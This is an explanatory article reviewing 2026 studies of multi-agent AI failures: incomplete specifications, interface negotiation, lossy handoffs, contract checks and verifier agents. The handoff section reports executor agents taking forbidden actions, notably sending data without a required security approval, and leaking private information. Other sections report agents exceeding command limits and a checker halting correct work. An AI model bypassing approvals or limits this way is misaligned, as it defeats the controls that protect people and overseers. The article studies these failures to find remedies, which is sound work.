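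The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. The 20.15% is the share of failed runs that the method rescued, so it would overstate the reduction in failures if the method also disrupted runs that were going well. ChatDev's eight original successes would also look like an unreliable baseline if that team's results varied nearly as much from one run to the next.

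Switching to a stronger model can help more than any of these repairs, and Jin and colleagues found that it rescued the most failures of every type they studied. Among repairs that kept the same model, a richer harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) worked best for execution failures. It rescued 33.5% of them, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative. The combined effect of different repairs also wasn't the sum of their separate effects. So the gains that Cemri and colleagues measured with GPT-4 and GPT-4o may be larger or smaller with a model from 2026, even if developers copy the prompts exactly.

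Restarting an agent doesn't fix faults in its instructions. *OrchestraBench* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a chain of arithmetic steps with planted faults. When a tool failed, the agent did the calculation by hand and always recovered. When the instruction didn't make clear which operation to perform, the agent reached the right answer in only 30% of 30 runs, and retrying with the same instruction reproduced the error. Success with the unclear instruction rose to 40% when the researchers presented the task as business work, perhaps because the context made the intended operation easier to guess.

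## How much does a complete specification recover?

The ChatDev and MathChat repairs changed the instructions and the checking together, so neither isolates the effect of better instructions. *The Specification Gap*, published by Camilo Chacón Sartori in March 2026, varies the amount of detail in the specification. Two agents each write half of a small program, and tests check whether the halves work together. Moving from the least detailed specification to the most detailed closed about half of the performance gap between the team and a single well-informed agent.

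### One class written by two agents

The programs are Python classes, which combine stored data with the functions, called methods, that read and change it. One method, the constructor, sets up the initial data. The classes come from ClassEval, which *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) describes as 100 tasks with about 33 tests each. Chacón Sartori used 51 of the tasks.

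Each class had four versions of its specification, with progressively less detail. The fullest explained what every method does and returns, and the barest gave only the methods' names and arguments.

The two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4, divided the methods between them and could not exchange messages. Neither saw the original constructor, so each had to decide how to store the data. Chacón Sartori also instructed one agent to store collections as lists, which keep items in sequence, and the other to use dictionaries, which store each item under a key. The single agent used as the ceiling wrote the whole class, saw the constructor and was not told which structure to use.

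One of the classes, AssessmentSystem, keeps students' grades and has six methods and 31 tests. In its fullest specification, the entry for adding a score names the dictionary that holds the students and shows a sample record with a name, a year, a subject and the course scores. The barest specification has no descriptions or examples. From that version, the agents produced two incompatible designs:

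| | Agent told to use lists | Agent told to use dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Methods it wrote | Add a student, average for a student, average for a course | Add a score, students who failed a course, top student |
| Student records | An empty list | An empty dictionary |
| Scores | A list with one record per score | A dictionary with one entry per student and course |
| How it finds a score | Searches the whole list | Looks up the entry by its key |

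If the combined class uses the first agent's constructor, it stores the scores in a list, and the second agent's code crashes when it tries to file a score under a student and a course. If the class uses the second agent's constructor, the program crashes when it tries to add a student, because a dictionary has no append method.

At least one error did not come from the clash. The second agent's method for finding students who failed a course returns a dictionary, but the full specification asks for a list of names. A single agent with the bare specification could easily have made the same mistake.

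### Pass rates at four levels of detail

The next table shows the average share of tests passed. The last column counts the classes on which the team passed fewer than half of the tests.

| Specification | One agent | Two agents | Difference (points) | Classes the team mostly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions | 88.6% | 58.2% | 30.4 | 18 of 51 |
| Some detail removed | 77.8% | 43.0% | 34.8 | 28 of 51 |
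| More detail removed | 66.0% | 36.5% | 29.5 | 35 of 51 |
| Names and arguments only | 55.8% | 24.6% | 31.2 | 43 of 51 |

With the fully informed single agent as the ceiling, the formula for gap recovery gives

(58.2 − 24.6) / (88.6 − 24.6) = 33.6 / 64.0 = 52.5%

The full specification therefore recovers about 52% of the distance. It lowers the share of tests the team fails from 75.4% with the bare specification to 41.8%, which removes 45% of the test failures. If a failure means a class on which the team passed fewer than half of the tests, the full specification removes 58% of failures, since the number of such classes fell from 43 to 18.

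The result held with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Chacón Sartori ran three times on 50 classes. Its teams' scores rose from 25.4% to 61.1%, recovering 58% of the gap to the 86.6% ceiling. The averages varied by no more than about two points between runs, although results for individual classes could vary widely.

The single agent gained almost as much from the full specification as the team did, 32.8 points compared with 33.6. Much of the added detail was therefore information that any programmer would need, such as what a method should return. The difference between one agent and two stayed at about 30 points, but it should have shrunk if the specification had mainly helped the agents agree.

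As a ratio, the team passed 44% as many tests as the single agent with the bare specification and 66% as many with the full one. The ratio is the better comparison if a test passes only when the code is both correct and compatible, because the rates of meeting those two requirements multiply. On that reading, the added detail helped the halves fit together, but a third of the otherwise passable tests still failed.

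Results also varied widely between classes. The number of methods in a class did not predict how far the team fell behind. Classes with simple data, for which the choice between a list and a dictionary hardly matters, tended to be easy for both the team and the single agent. With the full specification, the team beat the single agent on about 14% of the classes, sometimes because the preference imposed on one agent happened to match what the tests expected.

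### Was the problem missing information or poor coordination?

The single agent had an advantage because it could see the constructor, which the team could not see even at the fullest specification level. A constructor line that sets up an empty dictionary settles the question on which the two agents disagreed. Chacón Sartori therefore ran a second experiment on 50 classes, testing both the single agent and the team with and without the constructor.

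| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, full specification | 88.4% | 81.1% |
| Two agents, full specification | 70.8% | 59.3% |
| One agent, bare specification | 56.5% | 44.8% |
| Two agents, bare specification | 43.5% | 24.9% |

With the full specification, the team without the constructor trails the single agent with the constructor by 29.1 points. Showing the team the constructor narrows the gap by 11.5 points, to 17.6. The missing information explains about 40% of the original gap, and Chacón Sartori attributes the rest to coordination.

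The experiment also changes the estimate of what a complete specification can do, because a specification that leaves out how the data are stored isn't complete. If the constructor counts as part of the specification, the team's score rises from 24.9% to 70.8%, which recovers 72% of the gap to the 88.4% ceiling. Adding only the constructor to the bare specification raised the team's score by 18.6 points, and in a class like AssessmentSystem the constructor is a single line.

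Chacón Sartori argues that the imposed preferences can't explain the remaining 17.6 points, since both agents now saw the same constructor and were told to keep it unchanged. But the preferences were still in their instructions. An agent told to keep a dictionary and also to store collections as lists has contradictory instructions, which the single agent did not have. Some of the 17.6 points may therefore come from a misleading instruction rather than from dividing the work. Testing a team without the preferences and a single agent with one of them would separate these effects.

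### Can another agent merge the halves?

A developer might have another agent repair clashes between the halves afterwards. Chacón Sartori tested this on 53 classes. Agents with opposite preferences wrote the two halves of each class from the bare specification, and a merging agent then had to produce one working class from them.

Some of the merging agents also received a conflict report from a program that parsed the two halves and compared their structure. It could find, for example, a field that one agent had made a list and the other a dictionary. The program is cheap to run because it doesn't call a language model, and its reports were accurate where the specification was poor. At the barest specification level in the main experiment, it flagged 30 classes, and the team had mostly failed 29 of them. It missed 14 other failures, since two agents can both choose dictionaries and still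 use different keys.

| What the merging agent received with the two halves | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Bare specification | 52.7% |
| Bare specification and conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification and conflict report | 82.3% |

The full specification added 36.2 points, and the conflict report added nothing. With a bare specification, the merging agent can learn from the report that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary, but not which of them the tests require. On AssessmentSystem, the merging agent with a bare specification passed 14 of 31 tests without the report and 2 with it. With the full specification, it passed 30 either way.

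Chacón Sartori concludes that the full specification is sufficient for recovery, since the merging agent scored 88.9% with it, about the same as the 88.3% that a single agent scored when it wrote the same classes from scratch. But the merging agent would also be expected to score about this much if it ignored the halves and wrote the class itself. With the bare specification it scored 52.7%, close to the 55.8% that a single agent scored at that level in the main experiment. The results therefore don't show that the two halves contributed anything. One could test this by giving a merging agent the full specification with no halves, or with halves from a different class, and checking whether its score falls.

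"Sufficient" is therefore true in the narrow sense that one agent with all the information can produce a good class after two others have failed. Two agents with the same descriptions from the start reached only 58.2%, or 70.8% with the constructor. If the merging agent does rewrite the class, a developer could save the cost of running the first two.

#### Why simple concatenation scored zero

To set a floor for the merging experiment, Chacón Sartori also joined the halves without an agent, and the result passed 0.0% of tests. This is odd because teams in the main experiment scored 24.6% with the same bare specification and the same opposite preferences.

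Chacón Sartori says every operation in the AssessmentSystem example crashes because one agent uses lists where the other uses dictionaries. The printed code doesn't quite support this. The method that computes a student's average searches a list that the same agent's constructor creates, so it would run. This kind of mismatch also shouldn't affect classes with simple data, yet the average over all 53 classes was zero.

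The 0.0% seems to reflect how the files were joined more than how the agents performed. In the example, both agents named their class "Unknown" and wrote empty placeholders for their partner's methods. If a program puts both classes in one file, Python keeps only the second definition, so the second agent's placeholders replace the first agent's methods. A test that uses AssessmentSystem would also fail because no class has that name. The main experiment presumably took each method from the agent responsible for it, which would make the 24.6% the better baseline.

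### Limits of the experiment

The experiment's biggest limit is that it imposed preferences on the agents. Chacón Sartori defends this as realistic, because developers do reuse old prompts that contain conflicting conventions. But two copies of the same model without such prompts would probably make the same choice more often, so the experiment may overstate both how often the halves conflict and how much a full specification helps.

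Both models come from the same family and date from 2025. All the tasks were single Python classes, which few developers would divide between two agents. In larger programs, agents usually share files, run tests and read existing code, so they have other ways to discover a missing detail. The agents in the experiment also could not ask each other questions, and a quick message about whether the students were in a list or a dictionary might have replaced much of the specification.

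### Agents that negotiate an interface

In several experiments from 2026, coding agents could exchange such messages and were not given opposite preferences, but two agents still usually did worse than one.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) gave pairs of agents different features to add to the same program. The features were compatible but affected overlapping code. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pairs succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features. The agents could message each other freely and spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so. Messaging reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate.

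Khatua and colleagues attribute the result to agents often agreeing on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly but failed because they never discussed which values their code should use. In 50 failures the researchers reviewed by hand, the most common cause (42%) was that an agent had heard its partner's plan and then worked as if the partner were doing nothing. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.

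#### The closest test

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a negotiated specification. It used pairs of programming tasks whose solutions work together only if the agents agree on an interface, meaning the names, arguments and data formats that connect two pieces of code. Each agent saw only its own task.

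One pair comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers and network devices for known vulnerabilities. One agent had to make Vuls recognise one brand of network switch and record a standard name for the hardware. The other had to read that name and choose the matching software names. When neither agent knew about the other, the second built the hardware name itself, and the two edits conflicted. When the agents knew about each other or could exchange messages, the combined program passed.

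The researchers ran 35 of these pairs with Claude Opus 4.8, and 70 with three open models in two coding tools. The share of the gap recovered is calculated here from their success rates. The ceiling is the success rate of one agent that had both tasks.

| What the agents had | Opus 4.8, success | Gap recovered | Open models, mean success | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of each other | 57% | – | 53% | – |
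| Knowledge that a partner exists | 60% | 10% | 58% | about 30% |
| Free messages | 63% | 20% | 66% | about 70% |
| Messages at agreed checkpoints | 71% | 50% | 64% | about 60% |
| Messages and the partner's full task | 83% | 90% | 71% | nearly all |
| One agent with both tasks | 86% | 100% | 72% | 100% |

The Opus percentages are rough because they come from only 35 pairs. Compared with no contact, the Opus agents solved two more pairs with free messages, five more with checkpoints, and seven more with checkpoints and a separate inbox for each agent. The separate inboxes made no difference for the open models. The Opus agents used 43% more computation than a single agent when they could send messages and 14% more when they had no contact.

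In the last four rows, agents that had to discover each other's requirements by talking recovered between a fifth and 70% of the gap, while agents that also had their partner's task in writing recovered almost all of it. This agrees with Chacón Sartori's view that a fuller specification is a good way to coordinate agents, and it suggests that the 48% left in the class experiment is not an unavoidable loss from using two agents. But the agents that had their partner's task could also talk, so the written task may not account for all of the improvement.

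The logs help explain why messages alone recovered less. In the Opus runs, the agents mostly discussed the right thing, and in 74% of conversations about a shared interface they reached a concrete agreement. But they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit, because they mainly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. In 53% of the failures on these tasks, the edits merged without a conflict, but the two halves used different names, arguments or data formats. These mismatches are the same kind of fault as the list and the dictionary, but they arose without being planted.

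Mediratta and colleagues also tried pairs of tasks that required incompatible changes to the same code. Opus agents that could not communicate succeeded on 16% of these, compared with 62% for one agent given both tasks. Letting the agents exchange messages at checkpoints raised their success rate to 22%, and giving each agent its partner's task in writing raised it to 56%. As in the merging experiment, part of that last gain came from agents no longer dividing the work. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew.

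A simpler approach was to have the agents work in turn. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, Opus succeeded on 77% of the shared-interface tasks and the open models on 71%, at about the same cost as working with no contact. The second agent can read the exact interface from the finished code, but it has to wait for the first agent to finish.

#### Accurate messages and checked agreements

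The content of a message matters as much as its timing. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) had GPT-5.5 write code that used functions from Django, a toolkit for building websites, while a script changed those functions. When the model got no warning, its code failed once combined with the change in 105 of 108 runs. A short, accurate description of the change rescued 82% of the runs. A program generated that description from the finished change, so it was more complete and reliable than anything an agent could have sent halfway through its work.

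These failure rates come from tasks designed to cause clashes. In 834 runs on pairs of real Django changes, the same study found only one clash, probably because developers had already made those changes compatible during review. Nobody has yet measured how often parallel agents clash before review.

Software can also enforce what the agents agree. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces free-form messages with written records. An agent declares the interface it will provide, and the software rejects code that visibly departs from the declaration. If the declaration changes, every agent that relies on it must read the new version before finishing. Averaged over five models and three sets of tasks, these teams passed 52.1% of tests, compared with about 40.6% for teams using free-form messages and 47.1% for single agents. The records removed about 19% of the failures that occurred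 with free-form messages, but the teams generated 46% more output than a single agent.

This result differs from the finding that conflict reports don't help because the agents in AECP had already agreed on an interface, so a report showed them which side had departed from it. In the class experiment, the reports described a disagreement between two designs, neither of which the agents had to follow. Xue and colleagues add that comparing finished code comes too late, because each agent has already built on its own assumptions. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the agreements, though, because the system also passed on useful facts that agents had found in the code.

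Removing the agreed design from a working system gives a smaller estimate. *CodeTeam* (2026) describes a team whose planner writes a contract listing every file, its owner, its interface and the files it depends on. On 24 tasks, the full system passed 55.0% of tests. Replacing the contract with a direct plan lowered the pass rate by 5.3 percentage points, so the contract removed about 11% of the failures that occurred without it. Keeping the contract but no longer telling agents about later interface changes lowered the pass rate by 3.4 points. Neither drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and replacing the contract also altered other parts of the workflow. The agents without a contract still had a plan and the original request, which is far more than a list of method names.

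## What does a handoff lose, and how much does a fixed schema keep?

A complete specification is useful only if its requirements reach the agent that acts on them. Other agents first summarise the requirements and fit them into plans, and the last agent often can't see the original. A common remedy is to use a fixed schema for handoffs. In tests designed to weaken a requirement, handoffs with a schema preserved it far more often than free summaries did. The effect on the next agent's work is smaller. In the closest direct comparison, structured notes removed about 16% of the failures that occurred with prose summaries.

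### A missing approval becomes a formality

A handoff can mention a requirement but make it seem optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a case in which an agent has to send a summary to an outside vendor before a deadline. A reviewing agent finds that the summary needs approval from a security review and doesn't have it. The next agent's handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a "formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The executor, the agent that carries out the task, acknowledges the gap and asks to send the summary anyway.

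A handoff is well formed if it has the fields and data types that the schema requires, complete if it contains everything the next agent needs to know, and binding if its requirements still limit what that agent does. The vendor handoff could easily be well formed, since an approval field that reads "formality, will follow" is filled in and has the right type. The executor can also see from it that the approval is missing. But the handoff isn't binding, because the executor no longer has to wait for approval. The note that left out the librarian's closed days was incomplete.

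Sun and colleagues describe a binding requirement with four fields:

| Field | In the vendor example |
|---|---|
| Stop status | The agent must not send the summary yet |
| Prerequisite | Approval from the security review |
| Owner | The person or team who can approve it |
| Fallback | Request the approval |

They then ran 1,296 episodes of invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. In each episode, a reviewer with access to the full policy correctly identified a reason to stop. A separate model call wrote the handoff, and an executor that couldn't see the policy chose from a list of actions. The researchers varied how the handoff was produced. They counted a requirement as disabled if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or dropped something needed to act on it.

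| How the requirement was passed on | Requirement disabled | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, with all four fields | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that preserves the schema | 27.8% | 0% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Requirement fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated assurances that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |

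The measure of disabled requirements relies partly on status flags from the model that wrote the handoff. This seems not to have distorted the measure much, since five other models judged 240 handoffs without information about how they were produced, and their majority verdict matched the original classification 93% of the time.

Schema-preserving compression disabled 71% fewer requirements than repeated compression, and no executor that received a schema-preserving handoff took a forbidden action. But this comparison doesn't isolate the schema, because the two procedures also differed in the number of rounds and in how they framed the task. A model that reads several messages urging delivery may play down an obstacle whatever format it writes in. The rounds were also simulated, since a single model response produced every stage and the final handoff.

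A second set of compression tests shows how much these other differences could matter. One light summary disabled the requirement in 25% of episodes and led to no forbidden actions. Two rounds disabled it in every episode and led to forbidden actions in 54.2%. With three rounds and a message that the team had agreed to deliver, forbidden actions rose to 83.3%. To measure the schema's own effect, researchers would have to change only the format and keep the rounds and framing the same.

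### Repairing the handoff or instructing the executor

Sun and colleagues next gave each of 64 handoffs to two executors. Most of the handoffs no longer stated the requirement in force. The researchers either repaired the handoff text or left it alone and changed the executor's instructions.

| Change | Executor recognised the requirement | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
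| All four fields restored | 99.2% | 0% |
| All fields except stop status restored | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All fields except one of the other three restored | 91–92% | 0% |
| Executor told to check for visible authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Executor told that authorization is strictly required | 85.9% | 0% |

The full repair removed every forbidden action. But besides supplying missing facts, it changed the handoff's status flags and replaced its recommended action with the fallback, so even an executor that simply followed the recommendation would have stopped.

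A related test added one field at a time to newly written handoffs. Adding only the stop status, which told the executor to stop, cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero. Adding only the prerequisite, which told it which approval was missing, left the rate at 73.4%. This is good evidence that an agent can receive the relevant facts in a handoff and still take a forbidden action.

The prompt to check for authorization worked almost as well as the repair, but the requirement was still disabled in 95.3% of the handoffs. This may not matter if the executor is the last agent to read the handoff. However, an agent that later plans from the same document without the prompt will still see the requirement described as a "formality".

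The 85.2% figure probably overstates the danger in an ordinary team. The executor's basic instructions told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats. An executor that reads "formality" and sends the summary is arguably following those instructions. A developer could instead give it access to the policy or tell it to check permissions. A mild instruction to check permissions prevented nearly all the forbidden actions. The results also varied widely by model. Across all the ways of writing the handoff, DeepSeek V4 Pro in its thinking mode took a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes, and GPT-5.4-mini took none.

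The experiment can't show whether the repair also makes agents stop when they should proceed, because every task contained a valid reason to stop. An executor that refused everything would have scored perfectly. A fair test would include tasks where the approval had arrived and the agent should go ahead.

### A field with the wrong content

Handoffs also lose privacy rules more easily than facts. A scheduling agent may need to tell a colleague that someone is busy on Tuesday without revealing an appointment with an immigration lawyer. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, scored how well such restrictions survived, from 0 if all disappeared to 1 if all remained word for word. The average was about 0.80 in free-text summaries and 0.57 in summaries limited to 25 words. Nearly all the facts the next agent needed survived even the 25-word limit.

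When the handoff contained a vague restriction like "use discretion", GPT-5-mini revealed the private information 73% of the time. Explicit restrictions reduced this to below 15%.

The researchers then replaced the wording with a typed field that listed who could receive each piece of information. With a correct list, neither of the two main models leaked anything in 48 outputs. With a corrupted list, 44 of 48 outputs contained leaks, as many as with no restriction. The correct list came from the answer key, so zero leaks is the best case. In a real team, an agent would have to fill in the field, and a program that checked only that it contained a list of names would accept the wrong names.

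### Field names that never reached the coder

These experiments put handoffs under pressure or deliberately corrupted them. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) counted losses that occurred without such interference. Seven models were asked to build AI applications for simulated business clients. In the researchers' own harness, an orchestrator interviews the client and delegates the programming to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can read the files in a shared workspace, but it learns about the interview only from two free-text fields that the orchestrator fills in, one for the task and one for context.

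In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 had to make an application that reviews contracts. Each contract would arrive in a field called "file_data". The orchestrator had this field name but told the coder only that the text would be somewhere in the input. The coder guessed three other names, so the finished application never read a contract. It scored 0.37, compared with 0.50 for a similar build whose coder had been told to decode the file data.

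The audit covered 292 builds and counted 54 failures to follow the required input or output format:

| Cause | Failures | What was missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator had the field name but didn't pass it on | 29 | The name of the field that holds an attached document |
| The orchestrator never obtained the information from the client | 19 | The fields required in the application's answer |
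| The coder had the information and still made a mistake | 6 | The fields required in the application's answer |

Lost context therefore caused 54% of these format failures. The 29 losses were about 10% of all builds. The 54% figure can't be extended to all failed builds, because the audit looked only for exact field names, which a program can search for in the code. If the orchestrator left out a rule about refunds, the audit would not have found it.

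Even for field names, 29 is a minimum, because the audit counted it as faulty code when the orchestrator passed on a name only after the coder had finished. A breakdown by model lists two more attachment failures, in builds where the orchestrator had passed on the name. These don't seem to be among the 54, and including them would make the handoff share 52%.

A schema between orchestrator and coder can't pass on answers to the 19 unasked questions, because the orchestrator doesn't have them. The schema could still reveal that they are missing. If it required an entry for the output fields, the orchestrator would have to ask the client, leave the entry blank or make something up.

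Most of the lost names came from one task, contract review. The orchestrator lost the name in 24 of 42 contract-review builds, whose written specification had no section on the interface, and in 1 of 42 customer-call builds, whose specification mentioned the field. The tasks differ in other ways, but one sentence about the field in the specification may have prevented most of the losses that a handoff schema would otherwise have needed to catch.

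Stronger models also needed less help. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of its 18 builds with attachments. Contract-review builds that lost the name averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44, but weaker models probably also wrote worse code, so it is hard to say how much losing the name lowered the scores.

For three of the models, Srivastava and colleagues could compare the results with builds in Claude Code and Codex, which have no such handoff because the same agent reads the interface from a file and writes the program. All 54 of those builds with attachments read them, whereas the orchestrator and sub-agent lost the name in 8 of 54. The applications built without the handoff weren't always better overall. Without a separate optimization stage, Opus 5 scored 51.7% in Claude Code and 55.7% with the sub-agent. The researchers plan to give the sub-agent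 the interface as a file, which would test the remedy more directly.

### What a contract check can reject

A program can check more than field names and types if it knows what the values should be. Maat, a SynWe Group product, does this without a language model by comparing each handoff with a stored contract that may contain price limits, approved suppliers or tax rules. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) demonstrates the check on a pricing agent that applies a 40% discount where the client's contract allows 10%. The message has all the right fields and the arithmetic is correct, so a schema check would accept it, but Maat rejects it. In an insurance test, Maat stopped a payment of €1,310 because the policy allowed €810.

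Maat can't detect a false statement that breaks none of its rules. If an agent invents a medical reason for a payment of the correct amount, the handoff passes. In the vendor case, a similar program could block the summary until an approval field contained "granted". To detect an agent that wrote "granted" without permission, the program would also need access to the real approval record.

Elina tested Maat on six simulated workflows with Claude Haiku 4.5, usually after corrupting some of the data. The first version of the paper reported better scores in all six. It turned out that some of the scoring programs had counted every early halt as a prevented error, even if the work was correct. Elina withdrew the claim and reviewed all 94 halts by hand:

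| Reason for the halt | Halts |
|---|---|
| A planted error | 45 |
| A real error that nobody had planted | 13 |
| A justified request for a decision | 1 |
| A false alarm | 35 |

More than a third of the halts stopped correct work. Eight of these mistaken halts occurred because Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as an empty list of a patient's allergies, as missing information. Four others stopped correct refusals to pay because the contract check required the amount for a valid claim. Most of the rest came from a fault that carried over from earlier trials and made the checks too strict.

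Excluding runs with unjustified halts, scores rose by 8% to 29% in five workflows and hardly changed in software development. If those runs count as failures, the teams with Maat scored worse than the unchecked teams in four of the six workflows. Elina has since corrected the faults but has tested the corrections only on saved outputs. Even after a justified halt, another agent or a person has to correct the error and restart the work before the task can succeed.

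### When no agent owns the number

Some information can't be kept safe in a note because it changes while the agents work. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave a planner, an executor and a verifier a joint limit of 20 commands. Each agent had reasons for its own commands, and together they used far too many. Heng tried several ways to enforce the limit, with the same model and five runs of each:

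| Arrangement | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| Agents can see the current total | 4 of 5 |
| The harness counts and refuses further commands at 20 | 0 of 5 |
| The harness gives the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 | 0 of 5 |

Seeing the total made the agents more careful, and the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but only the harness kept every run within the limit. In the case of the missing approval, too, the agents knew about a restriction and nothing forced them to obey it. A developer could have the harness block the document from being sent until the approval exists.

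Some runs still failed even with no overspends. When the harness enforced the total, two of five runs on this task met all the requirements, up from none. With separate quotas, four of five did, but Heng had also stopped requiring the verifier's sign-off in those runs. An earlier version of the guard had no effect because it counted a different quantity from the one the benchmark graded.

A correct handoff can also go out of date before another agent uses it. In a customer-service test, Heng changed an account detail after the assistant had read it. Ordinary checks on the assistant's actions missed the problem, and the assistant acted on the old figure in 10 of 10 episodes. It never did so when the harness recorded what it had read and checked that information again before each change the assistant made. Heng changed the account details deliberately, so the test doesn't show how often such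 changes occur in normal use.

Checking each handoff separately may not be enough either. In another experiment, agents matched terms between pairs of vocabularies, and Heng then combined their work. In 9 of 40 tasks, the combined result treated two different terms from the same vocabulary as one. Checking each pair found none of these conflicts, while checking the whole network found all nine. Resolving them slightly lowered average accuracy, because every agent involved in a conflict removed its link when removing one link would have been enough.

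### The handoff tax

A short note can lose information and still help the next agent, which then has less text to read. If an agent does better with a note than with the full history, this doesn't show that the note kept everything important. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, propose a way to separate the two effects. Their "handoff tax" is the harm that remains after one accounts for the benefit of a shorter context. (*The Handoff Tax* (2026) uses the phrase for something else, the cost of having one model continue another model's run.)

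They measure each step's reliability as a loss, g = −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the probability that the step fails. The loss is zero for a step that never fails, and the losses of independent steps can be added. The tax is then

h = (G_note − G_history) + Σ [g(long context) − g(short context)]

G_note is the agent's total loss over the next few steps when it starts from the note, and G_history is its loss over the same steps when it continues with the full history. The sum is the extra loss expected from the longer context alone, which the researchers estimate from separate single-agent runs.

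Anchan and Sen tested this on a long list of financial transactions. The agent had to keep a running balance, and some entries referred to earlier ones only by an identifying number. Every handoff note had to contain the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions. The next agent failed on 2.0% of steps with these notes, which averaged 183 tokens, and on 5.2% with the full history. Without a correction, the handoff seems only to have helped.

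The lower failure rate makes G_note − G_history about −0.146. Adding the expected penalty of 0.172 for the longer context gives a tax of 0.026. One note in 100 also failed to carry over the balance correctly, which raises the total to 0.036. A tax of that size lowers the chance of completing the next steps by about 3.5%. Shorter notes, averaging 137 tokens, had a tax of 0.077, and notes of 255 tokens had a tax of 0.015.

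These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the tax of 0.036 runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the true tax could be zero. The correction is much larger than the tax, and if it were about a fifth too high, the estimated tax would fall to zero. The experiment used one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy fell steeply as the list grew. A model that stays more accurate on long histories would gain less from a short note, so the same loss of information would matter more.

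### Schemas against free text

Few experiments test whether the next agent does better with a structured handoff than with a prose summary of the same work. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*. They stopped an agent partway through a task and had another model take over. In the main comparison, the new agent received either the last part of the transcript or a structured note of equal length that listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work.

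The table gives the share of 739 tasks in which the new agent met every requirement. The last column gives the relative reduction in failures with the structured note compared with the recent transcript.

| Model that took over | Recent transcript | Structured note | Full history | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 52.1% | 57.9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.1% | 50.2% | 52.1% | 15% |
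| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35.0% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 36.7% | 47.2% | 51.6% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 30.7% | 42.9% | 53.9% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 | 27.5% | 36.5% | 42.2% | 12% |

The structured note helped every model on this measure, but the full history always did better. On the financial transactions, the note beat the history. Both results could hold if the histories here were short enough for the models to use well, so that replacing them with a summary did more harm than good.

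A recent transcript leaves out earlier events, so this comparison mainly shows the value of choosing what to pass on. For GPT-5.4, Li and colleagues also tested a prose summary. GPT-4.1 wrote both the summaries and the structured notes, which were matched in length. The structured notes led to complete success 9.3 percentage points more often than the prose summaries. The complete success rate with prose was therefore about 42.8%, and switching to structured notes removed 16% of the failures. The structured notes closed about 60% of the gap between the prose summary and the full history.

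Part of that gain may not come from the structure, because some of the prose summaries were cut off. In the 148 coding tasks, the model that wrote the structured notes also had information about which fields the next agent would have to report, unlike the model that wrote the summaries. Li and colleagues also chose tasks that depended on earlier information, where a good handoff matters more than in an average task.

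In the benchmark's coding tasks, the new agent wrote a progress report and did not edit or test any files, so the scores don't quite measure finished work either. Full and partial success also sometimes moved in opposite directions. With the structured note, Kimi K2 met every requirement more often, but its average score fell from 82.8 to 79.5.

The evidence from Xue and colleagues' written records and from MetaGPT's standard documents doesn't isolate the effect of the format either. Nobody appears to have changed only the handoff format of a working team and then counted how many whole tasks it completed, including any it had previously completed without a schema.

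## How much failure do verifier agents catch?

Judging by recent tests, a verifier agent would remove perhaps a quarter of the failures of a team that often fails, and could add failures to a team that rarely fails. A verifier can in principle catch any error before the team delivers its work, including a requirement lost in a handoff. But in those tests, verifiers let through roughly 40% to 50% of the faulty work they judged, and agents fixed only about half of the errors that their own checks exposed.

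### From detection to fewer failures

A verifier raises a team's success rate only if it detects errors, the team then repairs them, and false alarms don't lead the team to spoil correct work. The net change in the success rate is

Δs = (1 − s0) × d × r − s0 × a × b

Here s0 is the share of runs in which the work is correct before the check. The detection rate d is the share of faulty work that the verifier rejects, and the repair rate r is the share of those errors that the team fixes. The false-alarm rate a is the share of correct work that the verifier rejects, and b is the share of false alarms after which the correct work ends up wrong. Dividing by the original failure rate gives

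removed share = d × r − a × b × s0 / (1 − s0)

Suppose a verifier detects 60% of errors and the team repairs half of those. Suppose also that the verifier rejects 10% of correct work and the team spoils half of that. The table applies these rates to 100 runs of two teams.

| | Team with 40 correct runs | Team with 90 correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected | 36 of 60 | 6 of 10 |
| Errors repaired | 18 | 3 |
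| False alarms | 4 of 40 | 9 of 90 |
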